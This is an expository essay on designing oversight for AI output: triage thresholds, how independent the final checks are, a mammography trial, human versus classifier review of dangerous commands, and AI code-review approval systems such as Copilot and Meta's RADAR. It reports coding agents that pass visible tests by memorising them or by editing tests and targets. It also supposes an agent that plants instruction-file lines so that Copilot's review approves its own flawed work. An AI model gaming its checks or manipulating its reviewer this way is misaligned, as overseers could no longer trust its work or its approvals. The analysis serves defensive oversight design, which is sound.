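The top row shows why a pass from a check tuned to avoid false alarms is weak evidence that an item is good. Items this check flags are bad two times out of three, but a pass lowers the chance that an item is bad only from 1% to 0.8%. *Maestro Order* (Aksu, 2026), a framework for combining models with checks, gives the general rule that a pass multiplies the odds that an item is good by the share of good items that pass, divided by the share of bad items that pass. In the running example, that ratio is 95% over 10%, or 9.5, which raises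 the odds from 99 to 1 to about 940 to 1. For the check tuned to avoid false alarms, the ratio is only about 1.25.

The ratios of several checks can be multiplied only if their errors are independent. Aksu confirms the multiplication rule in a simulation that assumes independence, so the simulation supports the algebra but does not show that real checks make independent errors.

A team has good reason to set an AI reviewer's flagging threshold to limit false alarms, so that developers will tolerate it. But if the team later decides to merge whatever the reviewer does not flag and keeps the same threshold, it will also merge any defects the reviewer misses.

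A check can also have two thresholds, so that it accepts low scores, rejects high ones and escalates those in between. *Chow's rule* (1970) sets the thresholds by assigning a penalty of 1 to a wrong verdict and a penalty of c to declining to decide. If an item has probability p of being bad, accepting it has an expected penalty of p and rejecting it an expected penalty of 1 − p. The check should therefore decline whenever p lies between c and 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which c is 0.2, so the classifier gives a verdict only when it is more than 80% sure. With two possible verdicts, c has to be below one half, because otherwise declining would never have a lower expected penalty than choosing the likelier verdict.

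Chow's rule needs two changes for use in oversight. First, the threshold for accepting an item has to come from the actual loss, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections rarely cost the same. With a $20 review and a $100,000 loss, an item should skip review only if its chance of being bad is below 1 in 5,000. Second, the threshold has to account for errors by the final check. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) notes that Chow's rule is the special case in which the second model is always right. For a fallible final check, the threshold becomes C / ((1 − m2)L), where C is the cost of review, L is the loss, and m2 is the final check's miss rate. This is the break-even rule applied to a single item. It gives a threshold of 1 in 4,750 for the good final check and 1 in 680 for the weak one.

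The hard part is knowing p. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the confidence scores are estimated from data, as they are in practice. A model that reports 99.98% confidence may be wrong far more often than once in 5,000 items. *Cherry-pick Override* proposes a separate controller, which would at least take the decision away from the model. The controller authorises a verdict only above a set confidence, and otherwise declines to commit and leaves escalation to the application.

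*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) tested a two-stage arrangement of this sort. JEV is a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no explanation. The researchers accepted its verdict when the probability was high and otherwise passed the item to OpenAI's GPT-6, which costs 277 times as much. The main task was to pick the better of two answers. With a threshold fixed in advance, the two-stage system escalated 31% of 1,610 new items, cost 41% as much as GPT-6 alone and was 0.9 percentage points more accurate. On two harder tasks, it matched GPT-6's accuracy but escalated 74% of items, so it saved only a quarter of the cost.

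How a team picks the threshold matters a lot. When Li and colleagues chose the threshold that looked best on about 100 labelled examples, they had a roughly 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. Choosing it by a pessimistic estimate of accuracy cut that risk to about 5%. This is good practice for error rates of a few per cent, but a hundred examples are too few to show whether a check is wrong once in 5,000 times.

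### The argument for the strict rule

The strict rule, on which a cheap check may never accept, rests on four premises:

1. Triage is less accurate than the final check.
2. The errors of the two checks can be independent.
3. The final check has the capacity to see everything that triage does not reject.
4. A wrong acceptance costs more than delay.

If all four hold, the drawbacks of letting the low-effort check grant acceptance outweigh the effort saved. A defender of the tiered rule can respond to each.

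Triage is usually less accurate on average, but the premise that it is less accurate has to hold for the items it would accept. Li and colleagues found 2,332 items on which JEV reported complete confidence. JEV and GPT-6 were each right on 97.8% of them. Both models were right or both were wrong on all but 2 items, so escalating all 2,332 would have changed almost nothing.

This is strong evidence for the tiered rule on tasks of that kind, but it is weaker where appearances mislead, and anyone who wants a bad item accepted can write it up well. Li and colleagues also tested pairs in which the worse answer was written more elaborately. JEV's confident verdicts were wrong 7.9% of the time on those pairs, compared with 1.5% on pairs where the better answer was more elaborate.

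The same 2,332 items also provide evidence about independence, and on balance it counts against the strict rule. According to the benchmarks' labels, both models were wrong on about 50 items. Many of those labels may be mistaken, since a human check of 26 factual items that both models had supposedly got wrong found that the evidence did not support the label in 24. But GPT-6 would have caught almost none of the real errors that remain. A defender of the tiered rule concludes that the final check is a waste of money. A defender of the strict rule can reply that GPT-6 was never an independent check, and that a test suite or a person with other information might be.

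I think this mainly creates a need to show that the proposed final check catches what triage misses, rather than serving as a rebuttal.

 Kohli's nine judges came from seven developers, so using another company's model does not settle it.

When people do the final check, their limited capacity is the strongest argument for the tiered rule. With triage tuned to avoid misses, reviewers check 3,069 of the 10,000 items, and 6 bad ones get in. If the same reviewers had to check all 10,000 and their miss rate rose from 5% to just over 6%, more bad items would get in than under the tiered rule. Reviewers with three times as much to read could easily slip by that much. The strict rule holds up better if triage may also reject items. In the running example, 9,415 items survive triage, and reviewers would have to miss about 60% of the bad ones among them before the stack let in more bad items than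 the sensitive tier. However, the stack would still turn away 495 good items.

The capacity objection is much weaker if the final check is a model. At the price Li and colleagues paid, GPT-6 could judge 9,415 items for about $115. If it caught 9.5 of the 10 bad items that triage missed, the break-even loss would fall from $19,800 to about $12. Judging a large code change takes more computation than comparing two short answers, but even at a hundred times the price, the break-even loss would be about $1,200. Whether the model would catch those 9.5 items remains an open question, and the answer again depends on its independence.

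A wrong acceptance clearly does more harm than a delay when the action is a payment to a stranger, but not when it is a spelling correction. Delay can also be the more dangerous choice, as when a fix for a security hole sits in a queue while attackers use the hole. Defenders of the tiered rule want to treat these cases differently, and the break-even rule supports that. The difficulty is again in sorting the cases. If a fixed rule can't do it, another triage check must, and that check will have its own miss rate.

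### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening has this capacity problem because European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, and many countries are short of radiologists. A Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could decide which mammograms need a second reading.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report that the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for scores of 8 and above, marks on suspicious areas. They decided whether to recall each woman for further tests. If the software failed to produce a score, two radiologists read the examination, as usual.

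In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 105,934 women to this AI-supported procedure or to ordinary double reading. They reported 338 cancers found with AI support and 262 without it. Radiologists did 61,248 readings with AI support and 109,692 without it, a reduction of 44%. The number of false alarms was nearly the same, at 772 with AI support and 765 without it.

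The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. It did not rely on the number of cancers found at screening because a programme can find more without missing fewer, if the extra ones would never have caused harm. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) puts the ratio of the two rates at 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate an increase of up to 20%, so the AI procedure passed, but the result does not establish that it reduces interval cancers. The miss rate, which is interval cancers as a share of all interval and screen-detected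 cancers, was 19.5% with AI support and 26.2% without.

The programme cut the final check nearly in half and missed no more than before. This is good evidence for reducing a final check, but not for removing it, because a radiologist still read every mammogram. The trial also cannot separate the effect of dropping the second reading from the effect of the marks, which may have helped the remaining reader see more. Code review and content moderation would do well to run large randomised trials like this one.

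The interim results, from the first 80,000 women, give some idea of how many cancers automatic acceptance would have missed. In the AI group, 30,464 examinations scored between 1 and 7, and radiologists found six cancers among them, or about one for every 5,000 examinations. Among those scoring 10, they found one for every 14. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour, so finding each cancer in the low-scoring group took about 100 hours of reading. People will disagree about whether that is a good use of radiologists' time.

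The radiologists also had information that the software lacked. Of the 440 women they recalled after a score of 1 to 9, 114 had reported symptoms such as a lump. A programme that let the software clear mammograms would need another way to recall those women.

Readers and software tend to miss the same cancers. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the software gave its top score to 87–90% of the cancers that screening had found, but to only 45% of interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, which used Norwegian data, found that a newer version raised the figure for screen-detected cancers from 87.1% to 93.5% but did not change the figure for interval cancers, so the software improved only at finding cancers that people already find. The images explain part of the overlap, since only about 20–30%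 of interval cancers show highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram, and no reader can find a tumour that is not yet visible.

MASAI used one AI product, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists, all reading at a single centre. Tumours also do not adapt to the detection software, so the trial is not evidence that the method would be safe against attackers, who can. Many Swedish regions have nevertheless begun to adopt it. Lång and colleagues warned that if studies show the AI to be safe, radiologists may rely on it too much, and nine examinations in ten no longer have a second radiologist who might notice.

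## Choosing and testing the final check

Breast screening programmes can estimate how many cancers their radiologists miss, because many missed cancers are diagnosed later as interval cancers. A team that oversees AI output rarely starts with an estimate of how many errors its final check misses. It has to choose a candidate check, work out which errors it could catch in principle, and then measure what it catches in practice.

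### What each candidate can establish

The table covers five candidates. The first three rows draw on *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026), which sorts the evidence engineers can gather about a chip design by what it does and does not establish.

| Candidate | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running tests | The software gave the expected results on the inputs tried | All other inputs, and whether the expected results were right | Writing good tests |
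| Simulation | The system behaved acceptably in the simulated situations | Situations nobody simulated, and differences between the simulator and the world | Building the simulator and keeping it realistic |
| Formal proof | A stated property holds in every case the mathematical model covers | Whether the property, the model and its assumptions are the right ones | Expert time to state the property, and sometimes long computation |
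| Stronger model | A model with some error rate found no fault | Whatever that model tends to miss | Computation for each item, and the work of measuring the error rate |
| Trained person | Someone who may know the item's purpose and context found no fault | Whatever that person overlooks or does not understand | Minutes of attention for each item |

A test or proof checks code only against the specification it was given. Suppose a team proves that a sorting function always returns its results in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list also satisfies that property, because nobody required the output to contain the same entries as the input. Wang gives a less obvious example from hardware, where the instruction to "preserve throughput" could mean one transfer on every clock cycle, a certain average rate under uneven traffic, or a limit on delay. An AI assistant can build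 the circuit and write the tests for the same one of these meanings, so all the tests pass even if the engineer wanted something else.

Within those limits, checks that run something have a large advantage over checks that read something, because a confident explanation attached to a code change does not affect whether a test passes. Aksu recommends executable checks for this reason, and also argues that they do not wrongly accept work more often when a model is optimising for acceptance, which is too strong a claim for an ordinary test suite. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, cite work in which coding agents passed all the visible tests but failed hidden ones, in some cases because the program had memorised the test inputs.

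An executable final check can also use very few resources. *ProdPilot* (Khalid, Asif and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that prepares AI-written web projects for release by checking them against 50 rules, such as a ban on passwords in the source code. When a fix is reported as applied, the tool reruns the checker for that rule and accepts the fix only if the check passes. In a trial on 23 projects, this second run rejected 25 of 237 reported fixes. The tool cannot find problems that the 50 rules don't cover.

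Models and people are most useful where nobody can write the rule down, such as in judging whether a letter to a bereaved customer is tactful. A stronger model can still reject good work or accept bad work. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that model reviewers rejected correct code and accepted faulty code, sometimes with persuasive explanations that did not match the verdict. It also found that more elaborate prompts could make them over-criticise correct code. Monperrus, who favours model review, concedes that an unsure person will typically admit it, while a model may approve without mentioning any doubt.

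### Four kinds of independence

Choosing a different reviewer does not by itself make the review independent. Wang distinguishes four arrangements that people often confuse, each of which protects against a different failure.

Separate authority over acceptance means that the system proposing a change cannot alter the standard for accepting it. Otherwise, an agent asked to make a circuit meet its timing target could relax the target, and an agent with a failing test could edit the test until its code passed. The edit might be right, but it changes the requirements, so someone else has to approve it.

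Having someone other than the builder write the requirements protects against a misreading of the task that the code and its tests share. Checking with a second method, such as running the program as well as reading it, protects against faults that the first method cannot reveal. Tests that the builder never sees protect against code that works on the tests the builder has seen but on little else.

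Suppose a coding agent's own script asks another company's model to confirm that the agent's own tests pass. This arrangement has none of the four kinds of independence, even though it involves two companies. To get all four, a team could have a customer's engineer write the requirements and keep a private test suite that the agent cannot read or change. The team would then use only that suite to decide whether to approve a merge.

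### An experiment with separate verifiers

Sion and April tested how much a separate verifier adds when an agent builds software. They used three small Python services: one for documents and payments, one for room booking, and one for equipment loans. Each service had ten written requirements, a few visible tests and a larger set of hidden tests. They also used 46 seeded faults, each a small edit that made a correct program fail the hidden tests while still passing the visible ones.

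The builder, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, read the requirements and the visible tests, wrote the program, and added its own tests. A verifier then wrote more tests in a fresh context, without seeing the builder's conversation or tests, first from the requirements alone and then with the code in view. The verifier was either the same model as the builder or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The researchers registered their two main hypotheses in advance and ran each service five times.

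The same-model verifier detected 11 of the 46 faults more often than the builder's own tests did, and 1 fault less often. The two tied on the other 34. A split that uneven would rarely happen by chance (p = 0.006). GPT-5.5 did worse than the same-model verifier on 13 faults and better on none.

The same-model verifier's advantage over the builder's tests came from faults the builder had avoided but not tested for. In the payments service, for example, a key prevents a retried payment from going through twice. The builder correctly tied this key to the user but wrote no test for it. If a later edit tied the key to the login session instead, all the builder's tests would still pass. They never detected this fault or a similar one in ten attempts, while the verifier detected them in six of ten.

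The researchers' test runner had a defect: it called every test function without arguments, so tests designed to run over a list of inputs crashed on every program, including the correct one. This explained 282 of the 323 verifier tests that the researchers had counted as invalid. They had excluded invalid tests when counting detected faults, so the defect had, if anything, understated the verifiers' success. When they ran the tests properly, the first comparison became 11 faults to 0. Out of 230 chances to detect a fault, the builder's tests missed 34, GPT-5.5 missed 30 and the same-model verifier missed 9.

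The defect mattered much more for decisions about release. If every failed test counted as an objection, the same-model verifier blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. Repairing the runner cut the number of blocked runs to 8, and removing the tests that failed on the reference program cut it to 2. A working team has no reference program, so 8 in 15 is closer to the rate it would see. Fewer than 1% of the verifier's tests were themselves wrong, but a single wrong test can block a release. A builder agent exposed the defect by objecting that the tests were crashing instead of changing its code.

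This is good evidence for a fresh context, but much weaker evidence against using another company's model. The experiment compared only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may simply have been the weaker tester. GPT-5.5 also used about 70,000 tokens per run, compared with 126,000 for the same-model verifier. Most importantly, the builder never wrote a faulty program, so the experiment could not test whether a verifier of the same model would share the builder's misunderstandings, or measure how often the verifier would stop a program the builder had actually got wrong.

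### Checks that agents write

Sion and April's services were small and had precise requirements. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on a wider range of work, with 222 tasks that involve calling tools, changing a system's state or repairing code. For each task, the model had to write a program that passes or fails any proposed solution. The researchers then ran these programs on 4,993 hidden solutions, including unusual but valid ones and deliberate attempts to cheat.

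Depending on the model, the checks accepted 4% to 21% of bad solutions and failed to accept 30% to 79% of good ones. The benchmark's main score is 0 for a check that always gives the same verdict and 100 for a perfect one. The models scored between 10.6 and 62.1. GPT-6-astra scored highest, but its checks still failed to accept about a third of the good solutions.

A low miss rate can therefore be misleading. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed in detail, 88–96% of the wrong rejections came from checks that rejected every solution to their task. Such a check has a miss rate of zero but never accepts a correct solution. Testing it on one solution known to be good would have revealed the problem.

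The agents could test their checks before submitting them, but some submitted a check without ever getting a good solution to pass it. Others tested only solutions that fitted their mistaken assumptions. In one banking task, an agent listed the tools that a solution could use and left out a harmless lookup. Its trial solution did not use the lookup either, so the test could not reveal the mistake, and the finished check rejected all nine valid solutions.

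Published checks had faults too. Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks from existing benchmarks and dropped 45 because the original checkers or answer keys were defective. In 35 of those, the software that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. The checker described earlier has the same kind of fault, since its empty answer counts as clean.

### Models that make the same mistakes

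Checks that separate teams build can still fail on the same items. Engineers once hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and combining the results. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) recounts how Knight and Leveson tested this and found that the versions often failed on the same inputs, partly because the teams had read ambiguous requirements in the same way. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) explains that checks can also fail together because some items are harder than others. Suppose that 80 of 100 bad items are easy and no check misses them, while any check misses each of the other 20 half the time. Each check then misses 10 items on average. Two checks that don't influence each other will both miss 5 on average, compared with 1 if their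 errors were unrelated across all 100 items.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked for shared errors in more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. A model judging answers will therefore tend to overrate weaker models, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

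Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checks miss the same bad item. If m1 and m2 are their miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the joint miss rate is:

m1 × m2 + ρ × √(m1(1 − m1) × m2(1 − m2))

Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of open models judge the same true and false claims, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one method of reading them, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If the two checks in the running example, with miss rates of 10% and 5%, had these correlations, about 2.9 of the 100 bad items would get past both checks with same-family models and 2.2 with different-family models. A same-family final check that misses 2% instead of 5% would help more than switching families,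 reducing the figure to 1.7.

The benefit of mixing families was just as small in their own data. Pairs from the same family jointly accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families, and another way of reading the verdicts reversed the difference. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a team learns far more by testing its own pair than by checking who made the models.

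Adding models helps less than one would expect from their number. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed on the same 17 (5.2%). No method of picking among their answers could have got those right. Estimating this rate from the correlations between pairs of models gave only 2.3%, so pairwise figures can badly understate how often all the models in a group fail together. A panel can even do worse than its best member. On one of Kohli's datasets, the best single judge was right 84.2% of the time, and the majority vote of nine judges only 77.7%.

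A third and fourth model with the same blind spots would catch few of the items that the first two both miss, and would add their own false alarms. A second model is still useful, since reducing 10 missed items to 2 or 3, as in the running example, is a large improvement. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that correlated failures rule out the ideal benefit of redundancy but don't show that redundancy is useless.

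In most of this research, models answer the same questions, but in an oversight stack one model often reviews another's work. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer trained on similar data will share the errors of the model it reviews, but acknowledges that none of the studies it cites tested exactly that arrangement without an outside reference. Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors may correlate more strongly in that arrangement.

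### Testing people against a classifier

Models share blind spots, which seems to be a reason to make a person the final check. A person is a different kind of reviewer and may know things the models do not. In the Swedish trial, for example, the radiologists knew which women had reported a lump. These differences don't help, though, if the person misses nearly every problem.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large test of this. Claude Code is a coding agent that can either ask its user for permission before it runs a command or have an automated classifier screen each action. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and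 recorded whether the tester approved it.

Of the 1,053 commands, the testers caught 143 (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one of the two caught, which is enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Person caught it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
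| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The bottom-left cells matter most when choosing a final check. Of the 116 dangerous commands the classifier allowed, people caught 6, or about 5%. If the two had made unrelated errors, people would have caught about 16. A person placed after this classifier would therefore have added very little, and a person who could overrule it would have let through 800 commands it had blocked. The weak final check in the earlier calculations used these testers' miss rate of 86.4%.

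The testers also caught fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Anthropic does not report whether the vendor randomized the timing of these commands, so part of the drop could reflect differences between testers who saw few requests and those who saw many.

The 13.6% may not hold in other settings. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, which may have made them careless, although they knew that someone was evaluating them. Each tester faced a single planted command among many routine ones, so the study measures how well people notice a rare danger during other work, rather than how well a security engineer does when asked to examine one command closely. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and used the result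 to support making the classifier the default.

The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it gives no false-alarm rate, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Even so, the gap is far too large to attribute to the setting without better evidence. It refutes the general assumption that adding a person makes a stack more accurate, but it doesn't show that people review everything poorly. According to Anthropic, users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Some of the rejected plans must be matters of taste, but the higher rate suggests that people engage more with a plan than with yet another command in a long series.

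### Reviewers who see the model's answer first

A person who could catch a model's errors may still miss them if the model's verdict is already on the screen. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment on this, in which online workers labelled quotations from community conversations by theme. Five people labelled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three chose it. The number of annotators is 350 in the published abstract and 410 in another version of the paper.

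In the main experiment, workers who saw no suggestions chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had suggested. Workers who saw the suggestions chose 81–87%, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions. This second group was no faster but felt more confident. Telling workers that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent the shift.

The tasks had no single right answer, so this is evidence of influence but not necessarily of error. The workers were not specialists, but *The LLM Effect* (2024) found a similar shift among expert annotators, whose agreement with a model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they could see its suggestions.

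Influence from triage's suggestions is a problem even when the suggestions are good, because it makes the final check repeat more of triage's mistakes. It also makes triage look more accurate than it is. Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored 0.47, where 1 is perfect, against labels from people who had not seen its suggestions, and 0.79 against labels from people who had. A team that scores its triage check against reviewers who see the triage verdict could similarly overestimate triage and conclude that it is ready to accept items alone.

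### Qualifying a final check

Before a team relies on a check for final acceptance, it should test the check on items whose correct answers are known. The same method works whether the check is a test suite, a model or a person.

1. Someone other than the builder writes down what makes an item bad. The standard then stays fixed for the whole test.
2. The team collects known bad items from past incidents and by seeding faults into good ones. Many of them should be items that triage has passed. It also collects known good items, including unusual ones.
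3. The team sends one obviously good item, one obviously bad item and one test that crashes through the whole system. A crash or a skipped test should hold the item and count as no verdict. This would have exposed both the defective runner in Sion and April's experiment and the checkers that counted skipped tests as passes.
4. The team mixes the planted items into the ordinary queue, early and late in working sessions, and makes sure that the bad ones cannot take effect. An article by the company TinyFish adds that planted items must look like real work, and that the team should track each reviewer separately because an average can hide one person's decline.
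5. The final check records its verdict before it receives the triage verdict. TinyFish describes how a study of Paige Prostate, software that looks for cancer in tissue samples, required pathologists to enter their own classification first. If the final check is a model, the triage verdict should stay out of its prompt.
6. The team counts misses and false alarms for both checks on the same items, and fills in a table like the one for the 1,053 testers.

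The number of planted items limits how precisely the team can estimate the final check's miss rate. If triage passes 60 planted bad items and the final check catches them all, its true miss rate on such items is probably below 5%. If it misses 3 of the 60, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%.

Choosing the final check by overall accuracy can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose a team plants 200 bad code changes, and triage flags 140 and passes 60. A larger model catches all 140 flagged changes but only 20 of the 60 that triage passed. A test suite catches 92 of the 140 and 48 of the 60. The model catches more in total, 160 compared with 140. But if triage rejects what it flags and the final check sees only the rest, the model would let in 40 bad changes and the test suite only 12. If the final check instead decides on all 200 and can overrule triage, the model would let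 in 40 and the test suite 60.

Before comparing the candidates, the team therefore has to decide whether triage keeps its power to reject. It can then put the cost of a review and the miss rate for items that triage passed into the break-even rule. If a reviewer rewrites items, the team also needs to measure the effect of its edits, which can introduce faults. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) tests whether the final program is more correct than the original draft, and counts the faults that the reviewer repaired separately from those it introduced.

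## AI code review, from comments to binding approvals

In software, the final check has usually been a colleague's review. On GitHub, which hosts code for many companies and open-source projects, a developer edits the code on a separate *branch*, a working copy that does not affect the product. The developer then opens a pull request to merge that branch into the main one. A reviewer can respond with a comment, a request for changes or an approval. Administrators can require a certain number of approvals, often just one, and passing automated tests before a pull request can be merged into the main branch. Once a pull request meets every condition, the author can usually merge it with one click.

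An approval that counts towards this rule is a *required approval*, and it carries acceptance authority. Comments lack this authority, so even an alarming one will not stop a merge unless the team has set a rule that it should.

### Copilot gains the power to approve

Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, used to leave only comments when it reviewed pull requests, and these never counted towards required approvals. Since 1 September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot submit approvals that count towards that requirement as a colleague's would. The feature is in public preview and off by default. A company can forbid it everywhere or leave the choice to its organisations and repositories. A repository's administrators can also choose which file paths Copilot may approve, so a team might allow it for the documentation folder but not for the payment code. GitHub cancels the approval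 if the author pushes new commits, which prevents authors from getting a harmless change approved and then adding a harmful one under the same approval.

In a repository that requires one approval, a change can now go from its author into the main branch without a second person seeing it. The settings still require one approval, so someone who checks only that number won't notice the difference.

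Some features that were harmless when an AI reviewer could only comment matter more when it can approve. Copilot follows instructions from files in the repository, and GitHub explains that it reads them from the branch under review so that developers can test new instructions before merging them. An author can therefore change the reviewer's instructions in the same pull request that it is about to approve. A coding agent trying to get its work merged could do the same, for instance by adding a line that describes a missing security check as intentional. Administrators can reduce the risk by excluding the instruction files from the paths that Copilot may approve. Authors have less control over the rules in Anthropic's rival tool. According to Claude Code Docs' *Claude Approvals*, it reads the policy on who must approve from the default branch and applies the strictest rule where several apply.

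Copilot can also review code that Copilot wrote. In August, GitHub extended automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent (*Copilot code review*, 2026). A team that has turned approvals on should use a harmless change written by the agent to test whether Copilot's approval counts on Copilot's own work. In November, GitHub added a setting that matches the depth of review to the pull request, so that routine changes get a quick pass (*Copilot code review*, 2026). If Copilot may also approve, a model decides that a change is routine, reads it quickly, and then accepts it.

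Even when a team leaves approvals off, every Copilot review now includes an *approval assessment*, which shows whether Copilot considers the pull request ready to approve. The assessment has no formal effect, but a human reviewer will probably read it before the code. Seeing the model's answer first could sway the reviewer's own, as in Schroeder and colleagues' labelling experiment. A team that wants an independent human review would do better to have the reviewer read the code first.

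### A reviewer tuned to avoid false alarms

Whether an AI reviewer should have the authority to accept code depends partly on what its developers tuned it to do. OpenAI has been unusually open about its choices. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer trained as part of the company's coding models. The reviewer can search the whole repository and run code. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day, and it also reviews every pull request within OpenAI.

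The team put precision ahead of recall. *Precision* is the share of a reviewer's comments that point to real problems, and *recall* is the share of real problems that it comments on, so low recall means a high miss rate. Developers ignore or switch off a noisy reviewer, and a reviewer that nobody uses catches nothing. The team therefore wanted the reviewer to comment only when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost, which it wrote as:

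P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose the reviewer suspects a bug and has a 10% chance of being right. The bug would cost $500 to clean up later, checking the comment takes $20 of a developer's time, and a false alarm does $50 of damage, mostly by teaching developers to ignore the tool. The comment's expected value is $50 (10% of $500) minus $20 minus $45 (90% of $50), or −$15, so the reviewer should not post it.

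That is good advice for a reviewer that only comments, because someone else still decides whether to merge. But if the reviewer's silence merges the change, the team has accepted a 10% chance of a $500 bug to avoid a $20 check. By the break-even rule, the check is well worth $20 if it usually finds the bug. The formula has no term for bugs that the reviewer suspected but did not mention, and it needs one when the reviewer makes the final decision.

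The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that OpenAI's Codex agent writes entirely by itself. A team that merged whatever drew no comment would merge nearly two thirds of these pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start "treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety". They also needed a different checker for training, where they want to catch as many mistakes as possible and can tolerate false alarms. A team that wants a model to accept changes has similar priorities, except that a person must review each false alarm.

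There is fairly good evidence that the tool is useful as an adviser. Developers change their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, and the team has seen fewer merged changes that later need a bug fix. Both results come from a workflow in which people still decide.

The reviewer may also be less reliable on code that models write. As the team gave it less computation, the share of known bugs it found fell faster on Codex's code than on people's code, and was lower throughout. The same underlying model generates and reviews the code, so shared blind spots could explain this, but Codex's bugs might also be harder to find. The test used only bugs that someone had already identified, so it left out any that everyone, including the reviewer, had missed.

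### How RADAR lands code at Meta

Meta has gone much further with RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), a system built to accept code changes. RADAR puts each change, or "diff," through a series of checks. It merges, or "lands," the diffs that pass every check and sends the rest to a person.

What a change has to pass depends first on who or what wrote it. Adams and colleagues describe four kinds of source.

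| Source of the change | What lets the source into the system | Risk score the change needs | Does a model read each change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that makes the same mechanical edit everywhere | People approved the program once | None | No |
| A bulk edit written by a language model | People reviewed its configuration | Usually among the safest 20% | Yes |
| An AI agent following a preset task, called a runbook | 60 days with no production incident, few reverts and few human rejections | Among the safest 50% for runbooks on a trusted list, otherwise 20% | Yes |
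| A person | An eligible job and a place on an on-call rota | Among the safest 5% by default | Yes |

The mechanical edits resemble the shop's list of payment cards in the ICO's guidance because people judged the rule in advance and no model makes any judgment about an individual edit. Runbooks get the closest supervision. Their daily limits range from 10 to 2,000 changes per runbook, and Meta permanently blocks runbooks that have caused incidents or that touch sensitive areas.

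Whatever a change's source, RADAR does not land it if it affects open-source code, code that already needs extra reviews, or code that falls under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act (SOX), the US law on financial reporting. It also does not land changes written by people if they contain certain phrases or touch certain files.

The risk score comes from a machine-learning model that predicts how likely a change is to cause a production incident. Individual organisations within Meta can set their own thresholds, and one has relaxed its threshold for bots so much that the score hardly matters there.

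A language model then reads the change itself. It checks whether each part fits a safe category, such as removing unused code or adding tests, and looks for signs of risk, such as a logic error or an exposed password. It may accept the change only if every part is safe and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. A single sign of risk sends the change to a person. RADAR also runs deterministic validation, meaning fixed-rule checks that give the same answer every time. For example, changes written by people need acceptable results from the automated builds and tests.

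A bot's change that passes every check lands after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. The delay is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because the change lands even if nobody opens it. A person's change can receive one of two levels of approval. At the lower level, the author can land the change immediately and a colleague reviews it afterwards. At the higher level, which has stricter criteria, no colleague ever has to review it. The author can always ask for a human review instead.

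So RADAR does accept code, using several checks that work in different ways. If the language model wrongly approves a change, the risk score or the fixed rules can still stop it. Adams and colleagues don't report how often the checks fail together, which is needed to calculate the miss rate of the whole stack.

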